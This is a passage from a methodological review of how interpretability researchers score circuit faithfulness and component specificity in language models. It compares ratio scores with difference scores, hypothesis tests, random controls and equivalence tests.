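Miller and colleagues also found a mismatch between the circuit and its test. Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads outside it. This left all the connections among the remaining heads intact, including many that were not in the circuit, so the 87% describes a larger set of connections than the one they proposed. When Miller and colleagues ablated the excluded connections instead, the score rose to about 150%, which means the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than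 the full model did. That result can be explained without a small denominator.

The score was also higher when the names came in the order John, Mary, John than in the order Mary, John, John, and it rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the average activations for the ablation. Miller and colleagues recommend checking circuits in the worst case as well as on average. They argue that researchers who check only the average may select a circuit partly because its very high and very low scores balance out.

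### Are extreme scores an artefact?

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that extreme scores on single prompts are mostly harmless. They measure unfaithfulness, the distance between the recovered fraction and 1, so 0 is perfect. In one experiment, GPT-2 small completed phrases such as "The books from the shops" with a singular or plural verb. The researchers searched for a separate circuit of about 826 connections for each prompt, so a poor score could not come from fitting a circuit to other prompts.

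Most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one reached 20. For that prompt, a circuit of 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, while some larger circuits reached about 80. In this experiment, L was a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and a circuit's L can differ from the model's by at most 2. An unfaithfulness of 80 is possible only if the gap is 0.025 or less, which means the model barely responded to the change from a singular to a plural noun.

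To test whether this was typical, Wu and colleagues compared each prompt's unfaithfulness with the size of its gap. Because single-prompt scores fluctuate as a circuit grows, they used the worst score at the chosen size or any larger one. The correlation was negative, meaning that prompts with smaller gaps tended to have worse scores. When they removed the division and used only the distance between circuit and model, the correlation was positive, so circuits for prompts with smaller gaps were typically closer to the model in absolute terms. Both trends held up well across three tasks, two models and the circuit sizes they tried.

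The positive correlation is the stronger evidence, because dividing by a small number would produce a negative correlation even if the plain distance were unrelated to the gap. By plain distance, the circuits with very poor scores were generally not the ones whose outputs differed most from the model's.

Wu and colleagues favour pooling for two reasons. Methods for finding circuits usually average each connection's importance over all prompts, so a pooled score measures what those methods are designed to capture. Pooling also tolerates large relative errors on prompts where the model itself shows little effect.

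Pooling gives the most weight to prompts with strong effects, so it can hide failures on the rest. Suppose a circuit fully recovers a gap of 3 logits on each of 90 prompts, but on each of 10 others, with gaps of 0.5, it moves the output by 0.5 in the wrong direction. The pooled score is 265/275, or 96%. If those 10 prompts share a phrasing, the circuit fails on that phrasing every time, yet this lowers the score by only about 4 percentage points.

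Wu and colleagues' own results show that such failures are possible. They found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different phrasings of the same task, in some cases with almost no overlap. When they applied a circuit found on one prompt to a differently phrased prompt, L fell from 0.12 in the full model to −0.22. The negative value, which involves no division, means that the circuit favoured the wrong verb form.

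Their explanation for the negative correlation also leaves some room for the opposing view. On prompts with large gaps, the most important connections contribute much more, while the many minor ones contribute about the same as before. A circuit of fixed size therefore captures a smaller share of the total on prompts with small gaps. Its relative error there is partly real, although dividing by a small gap exaggerates it. Pooling measures how much of the total effect a circuit reproduces, but a researcher who wants to know whether the circuit works on each prompt also needs the individual distances.

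### The same fraction in medicine

In mediation analysis, medical statisticians split a treatment's total effect into an indirect effect, which works through an intermediate variable, and a direct effect, which does not. They divide the indirect effect by the total effect to get the proportion mediated, which is closely related to the recovered fraction. Circuit researchers borrowed the term "indirect effect" from mediation analysis for the change in output when they replace a single component or connection.

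If a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points, 6 of them through weight loss, the proportion mediated is 60%. If the drug instead lowers it by 6 points through weight loss but raises it by 5 through a side effect, the total effect is 1 point and the proportion is 600%. A circuit's recovered fraction can exceed 100% in the same way if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer.

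Mediation analysts usually advise against relying on the proportion when the total effect is small or uncertain, or when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Researchers can report the effects themselves instead. For a circuit, these are the values of L for the model, the corrupted run and the circuit, which Wu and Barez report for their three questions.

### What each repair loses

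Several groups have tried to make the recovered fraction more robust. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that keeps negative scores by default and marks a score as invalid if the gap is negative or below a set minimum.

Keeping the score's sign can reveal real failures. Seth and colleagues tested a circuit for the John-and-Mary task in Llama-3.2-1B that contained 70% of the model's small units. It scored 0.89 when they replaced the other units' activations with those from corrupted prompts, but −0.35 when they replaced them with zeros. The logit difference was 1.69 in the full model and −0.57 in the isolated circuit, so the circuit preferred the wrong name. These figures imply a denominator of about 1.7 logits, which is too large for the negative score to be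 an artifact of dividing by a small number.

A circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave a more extreme result. It scored 0.85 when activations outside the circuit were replaced with those from corrupted prompts. Replacing them with zeros gave −2.61, because the isolated circuit then leaned towards complying. Cutting scores off at zero would have hidden both reversals.

CircuitKIT's rule requires someone to choose a minimum gap, and it leaves some results missing. The missing results are not a random sample, because they come from cases where the model responds weakly or in the wrong direction. Results are also missing when the library divides a circuit's performance by that of a random circuit of equal size. In seven of twelve tests, the random circuit's performance was zero or negative, so the library printed a symbol instead of a ratio. Seth and colleagues regard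 those seven tests as the clearest successes.

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark avoids judging a method by a single circuit. It measures the recovered fraction f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and calculates two areas:

- **CPR** (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. Higher is better.
- **CMD** (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between that curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best.

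CPR suits researchers who want the components that improve performance, and CMD suits those who want to reproduce the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. If f is 1.4 over half of the size range and 0.6 over the other half, CPR is 1.0, the same as for a perfect match, while CMD is 0.4. CMD does not show whether f is above or below 1. Neither area shows the size at which a circuit fails, and circuits with more than half of the model's connections account for half of the range.

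CPR and CMD both still have the problem with the denominator. The gap is the same at every circuit size, so CMD equals the area between the circuit's and the model's raw performance, divided by the size of the gap. If the gap halves and the raw distances stay the same, CMD doubles. If the gap is negative, circuits that perform worse get a higher CPR.

Wu and Barez instead limit the score to values between 0 and 1. Their normalized deviation faithfulness, or NDF, is

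NDF = 1 − min(|(L(model) − L(circuit)) / (L(model) − L(corrupted))|, 1)

The fraction inside the bars has the same denominator as before. It equals 1 − F, where F is the recovered fraction, so the formula simplifies to

NDF = 1 − min(|1 − F|, 1)

NDF is calculated from F but contains less information. A circuit that recovers 70% and one that recovers 130% get the same NDF, and because the score is clipped to keep it bounded, every circuit with F at or below 0 or at or above 2 gets zero.

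The three marketing questions show how the repairs differ.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L(circuit) − L(model) | 0.14 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Recovered fraction | 2.15 | 1.32 | −1.57 |
| Under CircuitKIT's rule | 2.15, or invalid if the minimum gap is above 0.12 | invalid | −1.57 |
| Distance from 1, as used in CMD | 1.15 | 0.32 | 2.57 |
| NDF | 0 | 0.68 | 0 |

NDF gives a sensible score for Query 2, because the absolute value removes the effect of the negative gap and the circuit performs close to the model. But it gives the other two circuits a score of zero, although one differs from the model's performance by 0.14 and the other by 1.09.

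Small gaps still distort NDF, but less visibly. A circuit that misses by 0.05 scores 0.90 if the gap is 0.50, 0.17 if the gap is 0.06, and 0 if the gap is 0.04. NDF improves on the mean of unclipped ratios because no single question can dominate the average. However, the average still depends on how many questions have small gaps, so a reader can't tell whether a low average comes from bad circuits or from questions that barely affect the model.

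Wu and Barez offer evidence that NDF is useful. They took prompts on which GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias, found ten circuits for each, and switched off the gender-related features in the circuits with the highest and lowest NDF. The bias fell by an average of 0.81 logits for the highest-NDF circuits and 0.23 for the lowest. But they kept only 32 of 986 prompts, those with a bias above 0.5 in probability and at least one circuit with an NDF above 0.8. The experiment therefore supports NDF where the model's behaviour is strong, but provides little evidence about prompts with small gaps.

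### When the worse circuit scores higher

A circuit with a higher score can be worse even when the gap is large and well measured. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They calculated each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, then measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model on 100 others (or, for one task, how often it answered correctly). They recorded a misranking whenever the circuit with higher faithfulness did worse on the second set.

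Geng and colleagues used small networks with known circuits for ten of their fourteen tasks, and altered these circuits by swapping some connections for others. In one of these networks, the known circuit agreed with the full model 99.9% of the time. When they replaced excluded activations in this network with zeros, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. In those cases, the worse circuit agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often than the better one, on average. When they used activations from other prompts instead of zeros, the misranking rate was 1.1% and the average gap in agreement was below 0.1 percentage points.

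Misrankings also occurred among circuits that automated methods found in ordinary language models. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, ranking by faithfulness put the worse circuit first in 13 to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. Many of these errors may be noise, because the average losses were only about 1 to 2 points and each circuit's behaviour was measured on 100 prompts. The large losses under zero replacement are much harder to attribute to noise.

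Geng and colleagues suspected that the replaced activations disturb the circuit's own components, so the score favours circuits that tolerate the disturbance. They selected 100 misrankings that persisted on new prompts and restored some of the original activations outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. However, they tried up to 50 restorations per case, and restored activations can supply information that a circuit would not compute, so the method can help diagnose misrankings but does not replace the score.

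Their main faithfulness score compares the full output distributions of the circuit and the model, but they also tested the logit difference, which ranked the worse circuit higher in 16.4% of the pairs from automated methods in ordinary language models. The same result applies to the pooled recovered fraction. L(model) and L(corrupted) are the same for every circuit on a given set of prompts, so if the pooled gap is positive, the recovered fraction ranks circuits in the same order as L(circuit). Measuring the denominator more precisely therefore would not have corrected any of those rankings.

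## Difference scores and hypothesis tests as alternatives

Ratios are useful despite these problems because they have no units, which allows comparisons between tasks or models with different scales. Suppose that ablating a head in one model lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 2.0 nats on the target task and 0.5 nats on the comparison task, and that ablating a head in a second model lowers it by 4.0 and 1.0 nats. The ratio is 4 in both models. The difference scores are 1.5 and 3.0 nats, which makes the second head look twice as specific, but the second model may just be more sensitive to any ablation.

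Ratios are also reliable when the denominator is many standard errors from zero. Suppose an ablation lowers accuracy by 48 points on-task and 24 points off-task, each with a standard error of 3. The ratio is 2, and the denominator is eight standard errors from zero. The delta method gives an interval from 1.5 to 2.5 and Fieller's method gives one from 1.5 to 2.7, so the delta method is adequate here even though it is cruder. When the denominator is closer to zero, a researcher can learn more from the same data by avoiding the ratio.

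### The 200-question example without division

In the running example, the probe scored 60% on-task and 27% off-task, with chance at 25%. The difference score is 33 points, with a standard error of √(3.46² + 3.14²), or 4.7 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 24 to 42 points. The interval would be about as wide if the off-task score were exactly at chance, where the form B ratio is undefined.

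The log odds ratio is a difference on another scale. The odds of a right answer are 120/80 on-task and 54/146 off-task, and the difference between their logarithms is 1.40. The standard error comes from the four counts:

√(1/120 + 1/80 + 1/54 + 1/146) = 0.21

The 95% interval is 0.98 to 1.82, so the on-task odds are between 2.7 and 6.2 times the off-task odds. This ratio is stable because 54 right answers put the off-task odds well away from zero. With no right answers, the log-odds would be infinite. Log-odds are therefore a poor choice for a task where the model writes its own answers and almost never succeeds.

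A researcher who wants to claim that one effect is more than k times another can also test that without dividing. If a is the on-task score above chance, b is the off-task score above chance, and b is positive, then a/b exceeds k exactly when a − kb exceeds zero. The standard error of a − kb is √(s_a² + k² s_b²), as in Fieller's method, which applies the same test to every candidate ratio.

| k | a − kb (points) | Standard error | Standard errors above zero |
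|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 31 | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 27 | 13.0 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 16.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 15 | 31.6 | 0.5 |

The first row is the difference score. The data support saying that the on-task margin is more than twice the off-task margin, and barely support "more than four times", but do not support "more than five times". A paper that reported only the ratio of 17.5 would suggest a much larger multiple than the data support.

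The condition that b is positive matters because when a is positive and b is negative, a − kb exceeds zero but the ratio is negative. The researcher can either state the assumption that the true off-task accuracy is not below chance, or claim only that a exceeds k times b.

This test is also much less sensitive to the baseline than the ratio is. Raising the chance level by one point changes a − 2b by one point. The 28% baseline that turned the form B ratio into −32 only moves a − 2b from 31 to 34 points. The same test on the raw scores does not show that their ratio exceeds 2. Form A gives a ratio of 2.2, but 60 − 2 × 27 is only 6 points, with a standard error of 7.2.

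### Where difference scores mislead

A difference score depends on the scale used to compute it. A fall from 90% to 60% and a fall from 40% to 10% are both 30 points, although the first model keeps two thirds of its correct answers and the second keeps a quarter. These two falls are also equal in log-odds, at 1.79 each, but other falls that are equal in points differ in log-odds. A fall from 95% to 85% is 1.21 in log-odds and a fall from 55% to 45% is 0.40, although both are 10 points.

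The choice of scale can even reverse the sign of the difference between on-task and off-task damage. Suppose an ablation lowers on-task accuracy from 95% to 80% and off-task accuracy from 60% to 40%. The off-task damage is larger in percentage points (20 against 15), but the on-task damage is larger in log-odds (1.56 against 0.81). Neither scale is right in general, so a claim of specificity that holds on only one of them needs an argument for using that scale.

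Differences in answer format can also distort comparisons between tasks. A system that guesses scores 50% on two-option questions and 10% on ten-option questions. The raw difference is 40 points and the log odds ratio is 2.2, even though the system performs at chance on both. Subtracting each task's chance level from its score, on either scale, removes this error.

Subtraction does not remove an off-task floor effect. If an ablation lowers the on-task score by 30 points, and the comparison score is so close to chance that it can fall by only 2, the difference score is at least 28 points, even if the ablation has broken the whole model. The difference score may also have a narrow confidence interval, so readers can't detect the problem from the result alone.

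### A study that compares circuits by subtraction

Li and Subramani compared circuits using differences, and their design avoids several of these problems. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the John-and-Mary task, questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They tested five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

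They estimated how much each unit contributed to the right answer on each of 1,000 examples per task. For their main results, they kept the top 10% of units on each example, and a task's circuit was the set of units kept in at least half of the examples. They made the estimates with EAP-IG and RelP, two fast approximations to activation patching, and measured accuracy on 200 separate questions per task.

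Their main measure, the specificity gap, is the drop in accuracy on a task from ablating that task's own circuit, minus the average drop on the same task from ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits. Both terms come from the same questions, so they share a scale, a chance level and a floor. If the model is near chance on a task, both drops are small and the gap is close to zero. A floor therefore makes circuits look less specific by this measure, but more specific in a comparison between two tasks.

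| Specificity gap (points) | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 | 36.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

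The average of 5.4 points for heads and MLP blocks under RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models. With six tasks of 200 questions each, the sampling error of one model's gap is at most about 2 points, so of the ten gaps for heads and MLP blocks, only the two Gemma ones are incompatible with zero. Circuits made of individual neurons are clearly specific in every model, though the average gaps fell to 18.1 and 14.8 points when Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%.

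A task can have components of its own even when the gap is zero. Ablating the neuron circuit for the John-and-Mary task left accuracy on that task unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same in Gemma 2 2B when they built circuits from the 256 sparse-autoencoder features that recurred across at least half of the sentences. But when they ablated each sentence's own top features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name differ from sentence to sentence.

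Li and Subramani do divide in one place. To measure how much a circuit matters for its own task, they compare it with a matched random control and calculate what they call necessity:

(accuracy after ablating the control − accuracy after ablating the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

The denominator stays away from zero because it is the raw accuracy rather than the margin above chance. Suppose a model scores 51% on true-or-false questions, 51% after the control ablation and 49% after the circuit ablation. Necessity is 2/51, or about 4%. Dividing by the one-point margin above chance would give 2/1, or 200%.

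The small number is stable, but it says little about the circuit, because the model had almost nothing to lose. Li and Subramani make this point about Gemma 2 2B, which had a baseline of 51% on Boolean logic in the experiment with features. They regard its near-zero necessity there as expected. (Accuracy could in principle have fallen to zero, because they took the most probable token in the whole vocabulary as the answer. A model that still wrote "true" or "false" would have stayed near 50%.)

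They had the same difficulty when they followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through training. For most of that period, its accuracy on addition, the science questions and the colour questions was around chance, and they describe necessity as hard to interpret there. In the final phase, accuracy rose from 2% to 37% on addition and from 38% to 98% on the colour questions. But removing random components then did great damage too, because the model has only 272 heads and MLP blocks. On the colour questions, ablating the top-10% circuit did no more damage than ablating a random set of the same size.

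For the feature circuits, Li and Subramani also expressed specificity gaps as a percentage of baseline accuracy, to compare tasks with low and high baselines. The gap for neuron circuits in Gemma 2 2B is 26.0 points, or 29.7% of baseline accuracy. Raw baseline accuracies of 50% or more are safe denominators, so dividing by them changes little.

### Resampling questions

A difference needs a confidence interval, and the interval's width depends on whether the analysis accounts for both scores coming from the same questions. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly before an ablation and 140 afterwards, a drop of 10 percentage points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 4.3 points. But most answers probably did not change. If 24 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, a paired analysis gives a standard error of 2.5 points.

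A paired bootstrap takes this into account automatically. The researcher draws 200 on-task questions at random, allowing repeats, keeps each question's answers from before and after the ablation together, and calculates the drop. They do the same for the off-task questions, subtract the off-task drop from the on-task drop, and repeat all of this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these differences is the interval. Because a difference has no denominator, this method avoids the problem that made the percentile bootstrap fail for the form B ratio, where some resamples had a denominator at or near zero.

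Researchers should resample the units that vary independently. If 200 prompts come from nine templates and the claim is meant to hold for new phrasings, those units are the templates, because prompts that share a template tend to succeed or fail together.

### Comparing with random components

Resampling questions shows whether an effect would recur on new questions, but not whether other components would have had the same effect. For that, the researcher applies the same intervention to B matched random sets and counts how many have an effect at least as large as the chosen set's. If the count is r, the p-value is

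p = (r + 1)/(B + 1)

The formula adds the ones because, if the chosen set were just another random set, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 sets. Many researchers use r/B instead, which gives zero if no random set matches the chosen one. Phipson and Smyth (2016), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, describe this as a common mistake in genomics and find that it understates p-values by about 1/B. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula with the added ones is exact.

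The correction matters most when B is small. With 5 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, or 0.17, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 sets. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which ablates attention heads sensitive to the content or the abstract form of an argument, uses five random selections of heads at each size and reports the average with a 95% confidence interval. A rank-based test with so few selections could not reach significance at the 0.05 level. The interval also measures the precision of the average, but testing a localization claim requires knowing how much individual random sets vary.

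Random controls can overturn an interpretability claim. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranks the attention heads of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, by how well they match known regulatory links between genes. Ablating up to 50 of the top-ranked heads did not significantly lower the model's score, but ablating random heads did.

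To test for specificity, the researcher also calculates a difference score, the on-task effect minus the off-task effect, for each random set. In Huang's experiment on GPT-2, the selected heads' difference score was 0.139 nats, within the middle 90% of the random sets' scores (−0.130 to 0.163).

### Testing many components

A researcher who tests all 144 heads in GPT-2 small at the 5% level should expect about seven to pass even if none has a real effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/144, or about 0.00035.

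Comparing each head with the 143 others cannot meet that threshold, because the lowest possible p-value is 1/144. The researcher can instead use a permutation test on the questions. This test shuffles which of the 400 questions count as on-task and checks how often the shuffled difference in the head's effects is at least as large as the real one. Getting a p-value below 0.00035 requires at least 2,879 shuffles per head. For the 350,208 neurons in the largest model that Li and Subramani studied, the test would require about 7 million shuffles per neuron. The formula r/B would be especially harmful here, because it can give a p-value of zero, which passes any correction.

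The Bonferroni correction is strict, so researchers who can tolerate some false positives may prefer to control the expected share of false positives among the components that pass. It is simpler to choose the components using half of the questions and test them as a single set on the other half. This requires only one test, and the reported effect avoids the upward bias from picking the largest of many noisy values.

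### Significant on one task but not on the other

A significant on-task effect and a non-significant off-task effect do not together show that a component is specific, although researchers commonly test the two effects separately and draw that conclusion.

Andrew Gelman gives the standard example in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, and he and Hal Stern made the same argument in a 2006 paper. In one experiment, the effect is 25 with a standard error of 10, which is clearly significant, while in another it is 10 with the same standard error, which is clearly not. The difference between the two effects is 15 with a standard error of 14.1, so chance could easily explain it.

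The same thing can happen with a probe. Suppose a head's probe answers 64 of 200 on-task questions correctly (32%) and 54 of 200 off-task ones (27%). The on-task score is 2.1 standard errors above chance and the off-task score is 0.6 above, so only the first is significant. The form B ratio is 3.5. But the two scores differ by 5 points with a standard error of 4.6, which is no evidence of specificity. In the original example, where the on-task score is 60%, the difference is seven standard errors from zero, and the shortcut happens to give the right answer.

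Neuroscientists make this mistake often. Of 513 articles published in five leading journals in 2009 and 2010, 157 needed to compare two effects. In 78 of these, the researchers tested the difference, and in the other 79 they compared significance levels at least once. In roughly a third of the erroneous cases, the missing test would probably have been significant. One frequent version closely resembles a localization claim. Researchers find that damage to one brain area significantly impairs performance on a task while damage to neighbouring areas does not, and they conclude that the first area has a specific role.

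Researchers still infer that two effects differ without testing the difference. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examines studies that asked whether a treatment affects males and females differently. Only 29% of the analyses tested the difference, and the error was about as frequent in neuroscience as it had been a decade earlier. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* discusses a well-known experiment in which people received oxytocin and then played a game involving either trust or only risk. The effect was significant in the trust game (p = 0.04, one-tailed) but not in the risk game (p = 0.98). The researchers concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust, without testing whether the two effects differed.

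### Showing that an off-task effect is small

A non-significant result does not establish that a component has hardly any effect on other tasks, because a small experiment will usually fail to detect even a moderate effect. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* estimates that about 81% of psychology articles that discussed a non-significant effect may have treated that effect as absent.

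In the 200-question example, the off-task score is 2 points above chance, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8 points. The data are therefore compatible with an off-task margin of 8 points, almost a quarter of the on-task margin.

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the effect is large enough to matter. As Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, the researcher first sets bounds at the smallest effect that would matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out an effect above the upper bound and an effect below the lower one. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds. For the probe's off-task margin, that interval runs from −3 to 7 points, so with bounds of ±5 points, the test does not show that the margin is negligible.

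The bounds have to come from outside the data. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a medical example that uses 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, because patients with back pain report feeling slightly better at that difference. Interpretability has no such convention. A researcher might require the off-task effect to be less than a tenth of the on-task effect, which is the earlier test of a − kb with k = 10. The probe fails this test because a − 10b is only 0.5 standard errors above zero.

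Equivalence tests need fewer questions as the off-task effect approaches zero, which is when ratios become unusable. With bounds of ±5 points, a probe whose true off-task margin is 2 points needs about 1,350 questions for an 80% chance of passing. If the true margin is zero, it needs about 640, but no number of questions would stabilize the ratio.

For an ablation, the score on the comparison task must be high enough that it could fall by more than the bound. If the score can fall by only 2 points, the true drop will be within a 5-point bound whatever the ablation does to the model.

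A less formal alternative is to report how small an effect the experiment could have detected. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where they asked whether language models copy common and rare tokens with different circuits. They extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found only in the circuit for one frequency range also helped on the others, and they found no reliable evidence that the circuits did different things. They report that their test had an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own frequency range only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

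As a positive control, they also trained small transformers to follow two rules and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different groups of components. Their method detected the difference. Together, the two checks make it unlikely that they missed a large effect, although a circuit could still have a small advantage on its own range.

### Tests against random circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned random controls into formal tests for whole circuits. They tested four circuits that other researchers had found in language models and two that were deliberately built into networks. Of the first four, one performs the John-and-Mary task, another completes a span of years with a later year, a third continues a repeated sequence (the induction circuit), and the fourth fills in variable names in program documentation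 (the docstring circuit).

Their sufficiency test checks whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than at least 90% of random circuits, using 100 random circuits and a binomial test at the 5% level. To pass, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100, because one that is better than exactly 90% of random circuits would beat 90 or more about half the time. The John-and-Mary and year circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, and the other two passed against random circuits with 30%.

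A second test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when Shi and colleagues drew the random circuits from the connections outside the tested circuit, which tests whether the circuit's connections matter more than the rest. The docstring circuit failed when they drew from the whole model, so that a random circuit could include parts of the tested one. This version tests whether removing randomly chosen connections from anywhere in the model would have done as much damage.

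Shi and colleagues also found that removing the John-and-Mary or year circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, but not when they used zero ablation. They conclude that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage its removal causes.

Shi and colleagues call one of their stricter tests an equivalence test, but its null hypothesis is the reverse of the one Lakens describes. The test assumes that the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other, within 10 percentage points, and looks for evidence against this. A circuit can therefore pass because there are too few data. None of the four circuits from language models passed, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the test misses a real difference.

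Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used the sufficiency test in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, with the recovered fraction as the score and a target of 80% instead of 90%. They report repeating the random sampling ten times. If that means ten random circuits per size, the test could not reach significance at the 5% level, because a circuit better than exactly 80% of random ones would beat all ten about 11% of the time. The test would need at least 14 random circuits, and with 14 the tested circuit would have to beat every one.

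Hsu and colleagues also describe their circuits as "80% more faithful" than random ones. The test measures how often a circuit outscores random circuits, not by how much. A circuit passes whether it beats 80% of them narrowly or by a wide margin, so the result should appear alongside the scores.

None of these tests involves a second task, so passing them is not evidence of specificity.

### Which method answers which question

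| Question | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the on-task and off-task effects? | Difference score with a 95% interval | Depends on the scale, and an off-task floor inflates it |
| Does the difference hold on another scale? | Log odds ratio | Unstable if a score is close to 0% or 100% |
| Is the on-task effect more than k times the off-task effect? | Test whether a − kb exceeds zero | Equivalent to a claim about the ratio only if b is positive |
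| How large is the ratio? | Fieller's confidence set | May be unbounded if the denominator is close to zero |
| Does the chosen set matter more than an arbitrary one? | Matched random controls, p = (r + 1)/(B + 1) | Does not show specificity |
| Is the chosen set more specific than an arbitrary one? | Matched random controls, applied to the difference score | An off-task floor still distorts it |
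| Is the off-task effect negligible? | Equivalence test with bounds set in advance | Uninformative if the comparison task has no room to fall |
| Which of many components have an effect? | Correction for multiple tests, or selection and testing on separate questions | Small effects are easy to miss |
| Does a circuit reproduce the model better than most random circuits? | Sufficiency test | Ignores the size of the advantage and depends on how the random circuits are drawn |

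## How fixed cutoffs have shaped published localization claims

A researcher who scans a whole model for components that serve a task needs a rule for which ones to report. Many papers use a fixed cutoff, such as a ratio of at least 2 or the top 1% of units. The cutoff affects how many components a paper reports, and sometimes its conclusions about the model.

### How many components pass by chance

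Suppose that no head in a model affects either of two tasks. If the measured effects are independent and equally noisy, their ratio follows the standard Cauchy distribution described earlier, and the share of heads with an absolute ratio of at least k is

1 − (2/π) × arctan(k)

This gives a chance pass rate of 29.5% for a cutoff of 2 and 12.6% for a cutoff of 5. In a model with 1,024 heads, such as Llama-3.1-8B, about 302 heads would pass the first cutoff and about 129 the second, even if no head affected either task.

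Collecting more data does not lower these numbers, because four times as many prompts would halve the noise in both effects and leave the distribution of their ratio unchanged.

A minimum effect size helps. The table gives the expected number of heads, out of 1,024, that pass if the researcher also requires the on-task effect to be a given number of standard errors above zero.

| Requirement for the on-task effect | Absolute ratio of at least 2 | Absolute ratio of at least 5 |
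|---|---|---|
| None | 302 | 129 |
| Above zero | 151 | 64 |
| At least 1 standard error | 88 | 39 |
| At least 2 standard errors | 18 | 8 |
| At least 3 standard errors | 1.2 | 0.7 |

In the last row, the choice between ratio cutoffs of 2 and 5 hardly matters because nearly all the excluded cases fail the minimum effect requirement. Lee and colleagues' results on personal data were similar, with few cases passing at any ratio cutoff once they required a minimum effect.

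With a minimum effect, collecting more data also reduces false positives. If the minimum is 0.3 nats and the standard error is 0.15, the minimum is two standard errors and about 8 heads pass a ratio cutoff of 5 by chance. With four times as many prompts, the standard error halves, so 0.3 nats is four standard errors and the expected number of heads passing by chance falls to about 0.02.

Ranking heads by their ratios can mislead even when all the effects are real. Suppose 100 heads all have a true on-task effect of 10 points and a true off-task effect of 4, each measured with a standard error of 1. Every true ratio is 2.5. The smallest of the 100 measured off-task effects will typically be about 1.5 points, which gives that head a ratio of about 6.7. The head will rank at or near the top because measurement error made its denominator too small, and a second measurement would probably give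 a ratio of about 2.5.

Ranking by difference scores also favors heads with lucky errors, but less severely. The true difference is 6 points for every head, and the largest measured difference will typically be about 9.5. Remeasuring the selected heads on new prompts, as Huang did, removes the bias in both cases.

### What each kind of cutoff assumes

Using one ratio cutoff for every component and task is misleading when some denominators are close to zero or when raw accuracies have different chance levels, because the same multiple is then not equally meaningful in each case.

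When a study applies a cutoff to a score, such as a drop in accuracy, the number of components that pass is not fixed in advance, so a finding that only a few pass could have turned out otherwise. But the number depends on the score's scale and, if the score is a p-value, on the amount of data. Suppose a unit's average response to two kinds of image differs by a tenth of a standard deviation. The difference is typically about 0.7 standard errors from zero with 100 images of each kind and about 7 with 10,000 of each, so the unit would usually fail a significance test in the small experiment and pass it in the large one.

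Selecting a fixed share of components sets the size of the result in advance. The top 1% of 131,072 units is 1,311 units, whether the model has a specialized system of that size, a much larger one or none. Researchers who select the top 1% therefore can't present the small size of the set as a discovery. They can test whether ablating that set does more damage than ablating another 1%. If it does, ablating a small set is enough to disrupt the ability, but other components may still contribute to it.

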